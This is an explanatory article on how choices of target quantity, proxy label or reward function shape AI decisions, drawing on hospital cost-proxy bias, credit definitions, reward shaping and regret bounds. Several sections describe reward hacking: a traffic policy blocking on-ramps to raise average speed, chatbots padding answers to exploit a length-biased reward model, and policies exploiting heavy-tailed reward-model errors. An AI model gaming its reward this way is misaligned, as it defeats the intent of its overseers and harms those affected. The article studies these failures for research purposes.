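# How Sensitive AI Objectives Are to Small Choices in Specifying the Target Quantity

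## What it means to specify a target quantity

Specification sensitivity is the degree to which an AI system's results depend on how its builders turned a goal into a number. Every system that predicts or optimises needs such a number. A bank's credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will miss a payment, and a chatbot in training learns to give answers that earn a high score. The people who commission these systems usually begin with a goal in words, such as "lend to reliable borrowers" or "give good answers". Someone then has to find a quantity that a computer can calculate and that is close enough to those words, and there is usually more than one candidate.

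Suppose a hospital wants to help its sickest patients through a care management programme, which gives extra support to people with complex health problems. The programme has far fewer places than the hospital has patients. An algorithm could rank patients, but somebody must first decide what it should predict. The hospital's records contain bills, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, but no column for "sickness".

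*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces the steps by which many American health systems turn a programme's purpose into a number. The programme exists to benefit patients, but nobody can observe in advance how much a patient will benefit, so the builders assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most. Nobody can observe need directly either, so many builders treat the greatest costs as the greatest needs. The question "whom will this programme help?" becomes "whose care will cost the most?", which builders can largely answer from past bills. Each step is plausible, but costs also depend on access to care, so two equally ill patients can have quite different bills.

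*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) re-examined data from a hospital whose model predicted each patient's costs for the current year from the previous year's records. The hospital's programme automatically considered patients with the top 3 percent of scores. The data also contained two other outcomes the hospital could have predicted: avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses. The choice among the three outcomes noticeably changed the racial make-up of the selected group.

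The *goal* is what the people responsible want, stated in words but not yet in a form that a computer can calculate. In this example, it is to help the sickest patients. The *target quantity* is the number that the system learns to predict or maximise in place of the goal, here the cost of care. In a prediction task, the *label* is the recorded outcome that serves as the target quantity, so each past patient's total bill is a label. Cost is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. The *specification* is the full set of choices that leads from the goal to the target quantity. Sorting the patients by predicted cost produces a *ranking*, and giving the places to the k patients with the highest predicted costs is *top-k selection*.

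Many systems act as well as predict. A *policy* is a rule that says what a system does in each situation, such as which move to make in a game. A *reward function* scores states, actions or answers, and training searches for a policy that scores as high as possible. A programmer can write a reward function for chess in one line that gives one point for a win. No one knows how to write such a line for "a good answer", so chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, a reward function learned from judgments, to the comparisons. They then train a policy to score well on it. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Its target quantity is the reward model's score, which stands in for good answers much as cost stands in for sickness.

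### The choices inside a specification

Builders in quite different fields face the same few choices when they turn a goal into a target quantity, even if they don't notice making them.

- Which outcome to use. The hospital has its three candidates. An employer hiring salespeople could predict sales figures, or how well an applicant will work with colleagues.
- Where to put the cut-off, and how far ahead to look. COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in the American justice system, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". An arrest a week after the two years are up does not count.
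- Whether to predict a level or an effect. How ill a patient will be is one quantity, and how much the programme would improve that patient's health is another. The hospital's chain of assumptions treats them as the same.
- Which scoring rule to apply. Someone must decide how heavily each kind of error counts, or how many points each result earns. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, notes that one can easily construct data on which different criteria of fit produce dividing lines at right angles to each other.
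- Whose judgments to rely on, where no record settles the matter. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher. A formula that used her pupils' test scores rated her poorly, while her principal, her colleagues and the parents thought her excellent.
- How to combine several measures or several people. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool that prioritises homeless people for housing services, adds up three predictions for the following 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits. A plain sum is also a choice of weights.

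### Where the idea came from

Statisticians knew early on that these choices look ordinary. Hand's example is loan default, which lenders commonly define as falling three months behind with repayments. He points out that people chose this threshold, unlike the line between having a tumour and not having one, and that four months might work better if economic conditions changed. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), banks commonly used a threshold of three payments, or 90 days, long before the Basel II banking accords standardised the definition to some degree.

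Other definitions use more thresholds. Hand quotes a rule under which a credit-card account is "good" if it is at least 10 months old, was active in 6 of the last 10 months, had spending over $50 in at least three months of the past two years, and fell 30 days behind no more than once in those two years. Each of these thresholds could have been set differently. A lender that later changes the definition must relabel every customer from the raw data, which Hand observes lenders have often not kept.

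*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) examines how American employment law would treat an algorithm that discriminates although nobody intended it to. One source of such discrimination is the "target variable", the paper's term for the outcome that the data miner is looking for. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that an employer looking for "good" employees must first say which measurable property "good" refers to. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to choose, and some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others.

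Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, considers a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they will be late more often, and the definition will count against them even if they do better than others in every other respect. Barocas and Selbst conclude that since designers have to choose a definition anyway, they can examine its likely effects before settling on it.

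*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) examines how companies settle on a target quantity, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the team's projects was for a firm given the pseudonym CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, which meant one the dealer could finance. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team had almost no data on which leads had been financed.

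The analysts turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had these for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges whose boundaries varied by supplier. Someone then recalled a belief in the trade that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the task became predicting which leads had a score above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, from quality to financeability to dealers' decisions to credit scores. Too many leads had scores between 476 and 525, where the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. By then a business analyst was treating the proxy as the goal, explaining the failure as the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another.

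CarCorp seems fairly typical. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care and found that they adjusted their targets to the data they had. They swapped one outcome for another when the first proved hard to predict, or merged several into one. Validity was just one of five criteria they tried to satisfy, along with simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) recommends instead that the team state its ideal target before working with the data.

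Jacobs and Wallach adopted terms that social scientists had long used for this problem. A *construct* is something we want to measure but cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status. An *operationalisation* is a way of measuring it, such as income. Income would understate the socioeconomic status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether an operationalisation is reliable (similar inputs give similar outputs) and valid (it captures what it should). One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness and 96 the following year, which suggests the measure was unreliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other models' answers.

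Two of Jacobs and Wallach's points are important for specification sensitivity. The first concerns convergent validity, the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other risk scores that count arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two specifications can therefore give the same results and both be wrong. The second point is that a dispute over two measures sometimes hides a dispute over what the goal means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should then debate it openly as a disagreement about values instead of burying it in mathematics.

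### Level, order and decision

This literature established that the choice of target can matter. To measure how much it matters in a given case, one has to compare the results of two defensible specifications. Both must be defensible because switching to an irrelevant target could also change which patients are selected, but that change would be uninformative. The result of the comparison can depend on whether one looks at the scores, the order of the cases or the decisions. Here are four imaginary patients competing for two places, with the predictions that three models might make for them.

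| Patient | Total costs | Active illnesses | Avoidable costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | 6 | $20,000 |
| B | $45,000 | 7 | $9,000 |
| C | $30,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| D | $10,000 | 3 | $2,000 |

If the hospital restates total costs in thousands of dollars, every score changes but the order doesn't. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as taking logarithms, also preserves the order, and therefore the top-k selection for every k. If the hospital switches to active illnesses, B overtakes A and D overtakes C, but A and B still get the places. If it switches from total to avoidable costs, only B and C change order, but they are on either side of the cutoff, so B loses the place to C. The switch to avoidable costs changes the ranking less but the selection more, so a statistic that compares whole rankings can mislead anyone who cares about who gets a place.

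Levels do matter in some settings. CarCorp's line at 500 was a fixed threshold, and when a rule accepts everyone above a threshold, raising all the scores lets more people through even though their order stays the same. Levels also matter for policies that act under uncertainty, because these policies compare average rewards. Suppose one action earns a reward of 4 for certain and another earns 0 or 9 on a coin toss. The gamble averages 4.5, so a policy that maximises reward takes it. Taking the square root of each reward keeps the three results in the same order, but the certain reward becomes 2 and the gamble averages 1.5, so the policy switches. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number would not change the policy's choice.

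### Prediction error, model variation and gaming

Specification sensitivity is different from prediction error, which is the gap between a prediction and its label. A model could predict every patient's costs to the dollar and still select different people from a model that predicted every patient's illnesses perfectly. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect this difference, because they score a model against the same kind of label it learned from. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a critique of this "label-matching" idea of accuracy. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests. If the training data and the test data both use arrests to stand for crime, the test measures how well the model predicts arrests. Better data of the same kind, or a bigger model, would reduce the prediction error but would not change the target.

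Results also vary when the target stays fixed. Two versions of a model trained from different random starting points may rank some patients differently, though they perform equally well on average. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study a related kind of variation among near-best models, which are all models of the same type whose error on a target is within a small tolerance, ε, of the minimum. Some patients get a place under one near-best model but not under another. This makes decisions partly arbitrary, but all the models predict the same target. On the hospital data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that re-weighting the three targets changed the decision for more patients than switching among near-best models of any single target did.

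A system can also exploit a flaw in its target. Suppose a reward model gives slightly too much credit for length. A policy trained against it will drift towards longer answers, and its score will keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. This can happen with a single target, and it tends to get worse as training pushes harder. Sensitivity to the specification can occur without this pressure. The hospital's model only predicts bills, but it would select different patients under a different label even if nobody tried to raise a score. Exploitation can also occur without sensitivity. Ten candidate reward models might all overrate length, agree on almost every pair of answers, and produce chatbots that pad their answers, so a developer who checked only whether the models agreed would miss the flaw.

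## Why a small change in the target can overturn a decision

Some changes to a target quantity can never alter a decision, however large they look. If a hospital adds $5,000 to every patient's predicted cost, the same patients stay at the top of the list. Other changes look trivial but replace a large share of the people selected, or lead a policy to behave in ways its designers did not expect. The effect depends on where the two targets disagree and whether the system ends up making its decisions in those cases.

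### Changes that cannot matter

Policies are more sensitive than rankings to small changes in the target, because they collect rewards over many steps. The sum of those rewards is the policy's *return*. Designers usually multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step into the future, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³.

Like positive rescaling, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends, because every policy gains the same total, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). The best policy also stays the same if every run has the same number of steps. But it can change when runs differ in length, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). For example, if a robot loses 1 point for every step it spends in a maze, its best policy is to take the shortest way out. If the designer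 adds 2 points to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by staying inside forever.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a less obvious harmless change. An agent that earns nothing until the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. To do this safely, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the exit. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

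*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows with a short argument that these extra rewards cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) for arriving in state s₁. The second step subtracts Φ(s₁) for leaving it, which discounting turns into γΦ(s₁), so the two amounts cancel. The same happens at every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state and a final term that shrinks to zero. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

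For example, suppose a corridor has potential 0 and a doorway has potential 10, with γ = 0.9. Walking to the doorway earns an extra 9 points. Walking back loses 10 points one step later, which discounting reduces to 9, so the round trip adds nothing. If the designer instead gave 9 points for reaching the doorway and took none away for leaving, the robot could gain points by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not have the potential form.

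They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other addition is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this means no other form is safe in every environment, though people sometimes misread it as a ban on all other bonuses. He adds that in tasks with an end, designers need to fix the potential of the final state, usually at zero. The constant failed in the maze because adding it amounts to giving every state, including the exit, the same potential.

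*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies every change to a reward function that keeps all policies in the same order in a given environment. The designer can rescale the reward by a positive factor, apply potential-based shaping, or move reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, the designer can replace a reward of 5 in both with 0 in one and 10 in the other. Any change that is not a combination of these three alters the order of at least two policies.

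Even these guarantees apply only to the policies, not to the course of training. Bahrpeyma reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential, which in theory should make no difference, measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

### A bound for small errors

Few real changes of target are on that list, and switching from total costs to active illnesses certainly isn't. But if two targets are close enough, choosing the wrong one can do only limited damage.

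Suppose two targets never differ by more than ε on any option, and option A leads option B by m under the first target. Under the second, A can lose at most ε and B can gain at most ε, so A's lead is at least m − 2ε. A lead of more than 2ε therefore cannot flip. Likewise, in top-k selection, both targets select the same patients if the lowest-ranked patient selected under the first target is more than 2ε ahead of the highest-ranked patient rejected.

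Over many steps the errors add up. Let J(π) be the return of a policy π under the true reward function and J′(π) its return under a substitute that differs by at most ε at every step. The two returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). Now let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π′ the best under the substitute. The value lost by using π′ is its *regret*:

J(π\*) − J(π′) = [J(π\*) − J′(π\*)] + [J′(π\*) − J′(π′)] + [J′(π′) − J(π′)]

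Each outer bracket is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π′ is the best policy under the substitute. Regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the lost return, 2ε/(1 − γ), is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of 1 percent of the reward range reduces the return by at most 2 percent of the maximum. The bound and the maximum return are both proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the loss as a share of the maximum is at most 2ε for any γ.

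The bound limits the value lost, but behaviour can still change completely. Suppose an agent can do one of two jobs for ever, the first worth 0.51 per step and the second 0.49. Underestimating the first and overestimating the second by just over 0.01 each reverses their order. The agent then does only the second job and loses only about 2 points out of 100. Someone who depended on the first job would notice the change, even though it hardly affects the total.

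The condition that the two targets differ by at most ε *everywhere* is also hard to meet. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that earlier work on robust decision-making relied on this condition, but finds that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Defensible targets tend to be close on average rather than everywhere. For example, a hospital's costliest patients are mostly its sickest, but a healthy patient who had one expensive operation might rank very high on cost and very low on illness.

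### Close on average, far apart at the top

Suppose two targets each follow a normal distribution across a hospital's patients and have a correlation of 0.9. If the programme had room for half the patients, the lists of those ranked highest on each target would share about 86 percent of their members (1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation). If it had room for 3 percent, like the programme that Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied, the lists would share only about 60 percent, even though many people would treat two measures this closely correlated as interchangeable.

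| Patients selected | Shared members at correlation 0.9 | Shared members at correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 86% | 75% |
| Top 10 percent | 69% | 47% |
| Top 3 percent | 60% | 34% |
| Top 0.1 percent | 44% | 16% |

The choice of target matters more when places are scarce, because most of the patients selected score only just above the cut-off. To enter the top 3 percent, a patient must score 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, and the median patient in that group scores 2.17. If the two targets have a correlation of 0.9, patients who score 2.17 on the first average 0.9 × 2.17 = 1.95 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That average is barely above the cut-off, so such a patient has only about a 57 percent chance of making the top 3 percent on the second target. When half the patients get a place, the median patient selected is much further above the cut-off and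 has about a 92 percent chance of being selected on the second target too.

When places are scarce, a change of target replaces fewer people but a larger share of those selected. Out of 10,000 patients, it would replace about 720 of the 5,000 in the top half (14 percent) and about 120 of the 300 in the top 3 percent (40 percent).

The bound from the previous section cannot guarantee that the hospital selects the same patients under both scores. The two scores differ by 0.36 standard deviations on average, but among 10,000 patients the largest difference would typically be about 1.8. To guarantee the same selection, the hospital would need a gap of 3.6 standard deviations at the cut-off, but neighbouring patients near the top 3 percent cut-off are on average about 0.0015 apart.

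Changing the target affects the average result much less than it affects the list of names. Patients selected on the first target score an average of 2.27 on it and 0.9 × 2.27 = 2.04 on the second. Selecting directly on the second target would have given 2.27, so the hospital gets 90 percent of the possible gain even though 40 percent of the patients it picked are different. A correlation of 0.9 may be good enough for someone responsible for the programme's average but not for one of the 120 patients. These figures assume normal distributions, and the gain can disappear when one target's errors are more extreme.

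### What optimisation adds

Unlike the hospital, which chooses among the patients it has, a policy also influences which situations come up, and training pushes it towards the ones with the highest scores. Even if two targets disagree in only a few situations, training may lead the policy into those situations.

Developers usually test a reward model by its average error on a set of examples. If the average error is δ, a case that makes up a share p of the examples could have an error as large as δ/p. If every possible case appeared often enough, a very low average error would imply a small error everywhere, and the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound would apply. But how low the average must be depends on how rare the rarest case is, so no fixed level is safe for all data. For language models the rarest cases are extremely rare because there are so many possible token sequences (tokens are the pieces of words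 that a model reads and writes). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of sequences at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

As a safeguard, RLHF normally penalizes the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the one that training started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

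A reward model might score ordinary answers correctly, at zero, but overrate one bad type of answer by 10β. If the starting policy gives that type once in a thousand answers, the average error on its answers is only 0.01β. Training multiplies the relative weight of the bad type by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it then makes up 96 percent of all answers. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces rather than by its ordinary prediction error.

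More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that learns from comparisons of the starting policy's answers but cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited data, it converges to the best approximation for those answers. Once training changes the policy's answers, that approximation is generally no longer the best one, and optimising it gives a lower true return. This would not happen if the model could represent the preferences exactly and the data were rich enough to determine them, or if the policy's answers stayed similar to those in the data.

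Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but a policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so nobody could have found the difference between the two targets from data on human driving.

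In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without limits lowered the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | What the proxy gets wrong | Base policy | Optimised for proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
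| Pandemic control | Omits the political cost of some measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | Uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Three of these environments came from earlier research on reward hacking, and the tomato robot came from a set of safety tests, so we can't estimate from the table how often correlated proxies fail. In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

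Their main theorem gives a condition under which a correlated proxy is safe. Measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits over states and actions. A true gain is certain only if the proxy gain is larger than the square-root term, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The further the optimised policy moves, the larger the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments no policy can meet this condition, even though some policy would improve on the base policy by both the proxy and the true reward.

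The top-slice example fits this formula if one treats selection as a policy that visits only the selected patients. At ρ = 0.9, selecting the top half gives χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.44. The proxy gain exceeds the penalty, so some true gain is guaranteed. Selecting the top 3 percent gives χ² of about 32, a proxy gain of 2.27 and a penalty of 2.48, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The true gain was still 2.04 because the distributions were normal, but correlation alone does not ensure such a gain.

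The theorem also requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never did. This is because a correlation measured under the base policy doesn't constrain the reward in states that policy never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*).

Policies can also drift into unfamiliar states through small changes in their actions. In the insulin simulator, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy counted the cost of insulin. Its actions looked almost the same at each step, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences between actions, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, may therefore miss a large difference in results. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the two kinds of difference are the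 same for a chatbot that gives single answers, but not for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues ask when a KL penalty is enough. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and find that the answer depends heavily on how often X takes extreme values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

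If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, yet have no more true value than it does. They do this by very occasionally producing an enormous error. Suppose the probability that the proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³ under the starting policy. A policy that raises the probability of exceeding one million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the probability fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10, and using even rarer events to get the same gain would not reduce it.

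The same is true of selection by a cut-off. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions on the tails, if X is heavy-tailed and independent of V, the average V of the selected cases falls back to the population average as the cut-off on U rises. The very top of the list then consists of people with ordinary true values and huge errors. If X is independent of V but has sufficiently light tails, this average instead rises without limit, provided V has no upper limit. The hospital that kept 90 percent of its gain was in this second situation.

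Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

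Light-tailed error is also not enough to ensure that high proxy scores mean high true value if the error depends on the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of V but varies only in mediocre cases, where V is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre cases with large positive errors, and the average true value tends to zero as the cut-off rises. They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why earlier researchers saw true performance fall during RLHF even though reward models appear light-tailed.

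Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, since a bounded error cannot have extreme values. But a cap also changes the target. Beyond the cap, the size of a gain or loss does not affect a trading system's reward, though very large gains and losses may be most of what matters to its owner.

### Attributes left out

So far, the problems came from errors in measuring what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a target can also fail because it omits something, even if it measures everything it includes perfectly. In the paper's model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The person gives a machine a target that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the target's value.

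Their first theorem shows that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The machine doesn't need to be hostile to do this, and the result holds for any weights on the included attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Optimising a target that counts only revenue and engagement drives each of those to 7.07 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the site started with a total above 14.1, this leaves it worse off, though both the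 target and the true value may rise at first. A target that counts only diversity and well-being gives the same total but drives revenue and engagement to zero. The choice between two incomplete targets can therefore decide what kind of site it becomes, even when both improve it at first.

The loss in this example is modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing any attribute to an extreme must make the world either impossible or unacceptable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This is likely when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the others. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises completely, and a machine that optimises weakly or stops early may do only good.

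One way to prevent the loss is to have the machine leave the omitted attributes as they are. Every gain on the target is then a real gain, but someone would have to prevent side effects on many things that nobody has listed. The other way is to regularly update the target to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each update then improves the outcome until the omitted attributes matter as much as the included ones, provided the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing. Without the assumption about waste, the machine might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the target, and the only safe strategy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

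## Choosing the outcome to predict: health care and tax audits

Researchers have rarely had the data to swap one plausible label for another in a working system and see who would be selected instead. Two exceptions come from an American hospital and the US tax authority. Neither system used race as an input. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the hospital system selected, and it reversed which group faced more audits in the tax case.

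### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that ranked patients for care management programmes. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, together with their bills, diagnoses and test results. (These are the data that Watson-Daniels and colleagues later re-analysed with weighted targets.)

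The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3 percent of scores and referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who could decide to enrol them. The algorithm predicted costs from insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past bills.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

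A racial disparity appeared when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

The two findings are consistent because the hospital system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient. After controlling for the specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients in the sample cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had many more active illnesses (1.9 against 1.2).

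All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles for poorer patients, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care. They also discuss how patients and doctors interact, citing a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted noticeably more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The type of spending differed too. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

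A better cost model would not have helped, since the disparity was in the costs themselves.

To measure how many Black patients the programme was passing over, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the size of the disparity but does not forecast the results of any real system, because the simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have that year, which no algorithm could have had in advance.

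### Three labels for one programme

A second experiment shows more clearly what a real system could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, each with a different label: total costs, avoidable costs or the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the top 3 percent of scores in the remaining third.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
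|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A random 3 percent of patients would account for about 3 percent of each total, so all three models found people with serious needs. The patients selected by the models trained on total costs and on chronic conditions account for nearly the same share of avoidable costs, at 18.7 and 18.2 percent respectively, but 14.1 percent of the first group are Black, compared with 26.7 percent of the second. A hospital that chose between these two models by how well they found avoidable costs would have determined the racial make-up of its programme largely by accident.

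Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions raises the share of illness in the selected group by about two fifths, but lowers the share of spending by about a quarter. Whether this is a loss depends on what the programme is for. It was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost seemed reasonable. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

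Obermeyer and colleagues note, however, that care management reduces only some costs. It mainly prevents the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. This is a reason to use avoidable costs or chronic conditions as the label, although neither measures how much a given patient would benefit.

Counting chronic conditions has weaknesses as well. A plain count gives a flare-up of arthritis the same weight as heart failure. A condition also counts only if a doctor has recorded it, so patients who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are, just as their costs understate their need for care. The test results measure severity directly, and they show a disparity in the same direction.

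Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, but they caught few of the algorithm's mistakes. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores as it did, but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

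After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated part of it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, and changed only the label, to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

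Some improvement was likely because the new label included health and the test measured health. Still, the new label removed most of the disparity even though it also included cost, and nobody had to alter the model or give it information about race. In 2019 the two sides were still working on a version for hospitals.

### Who gets audited

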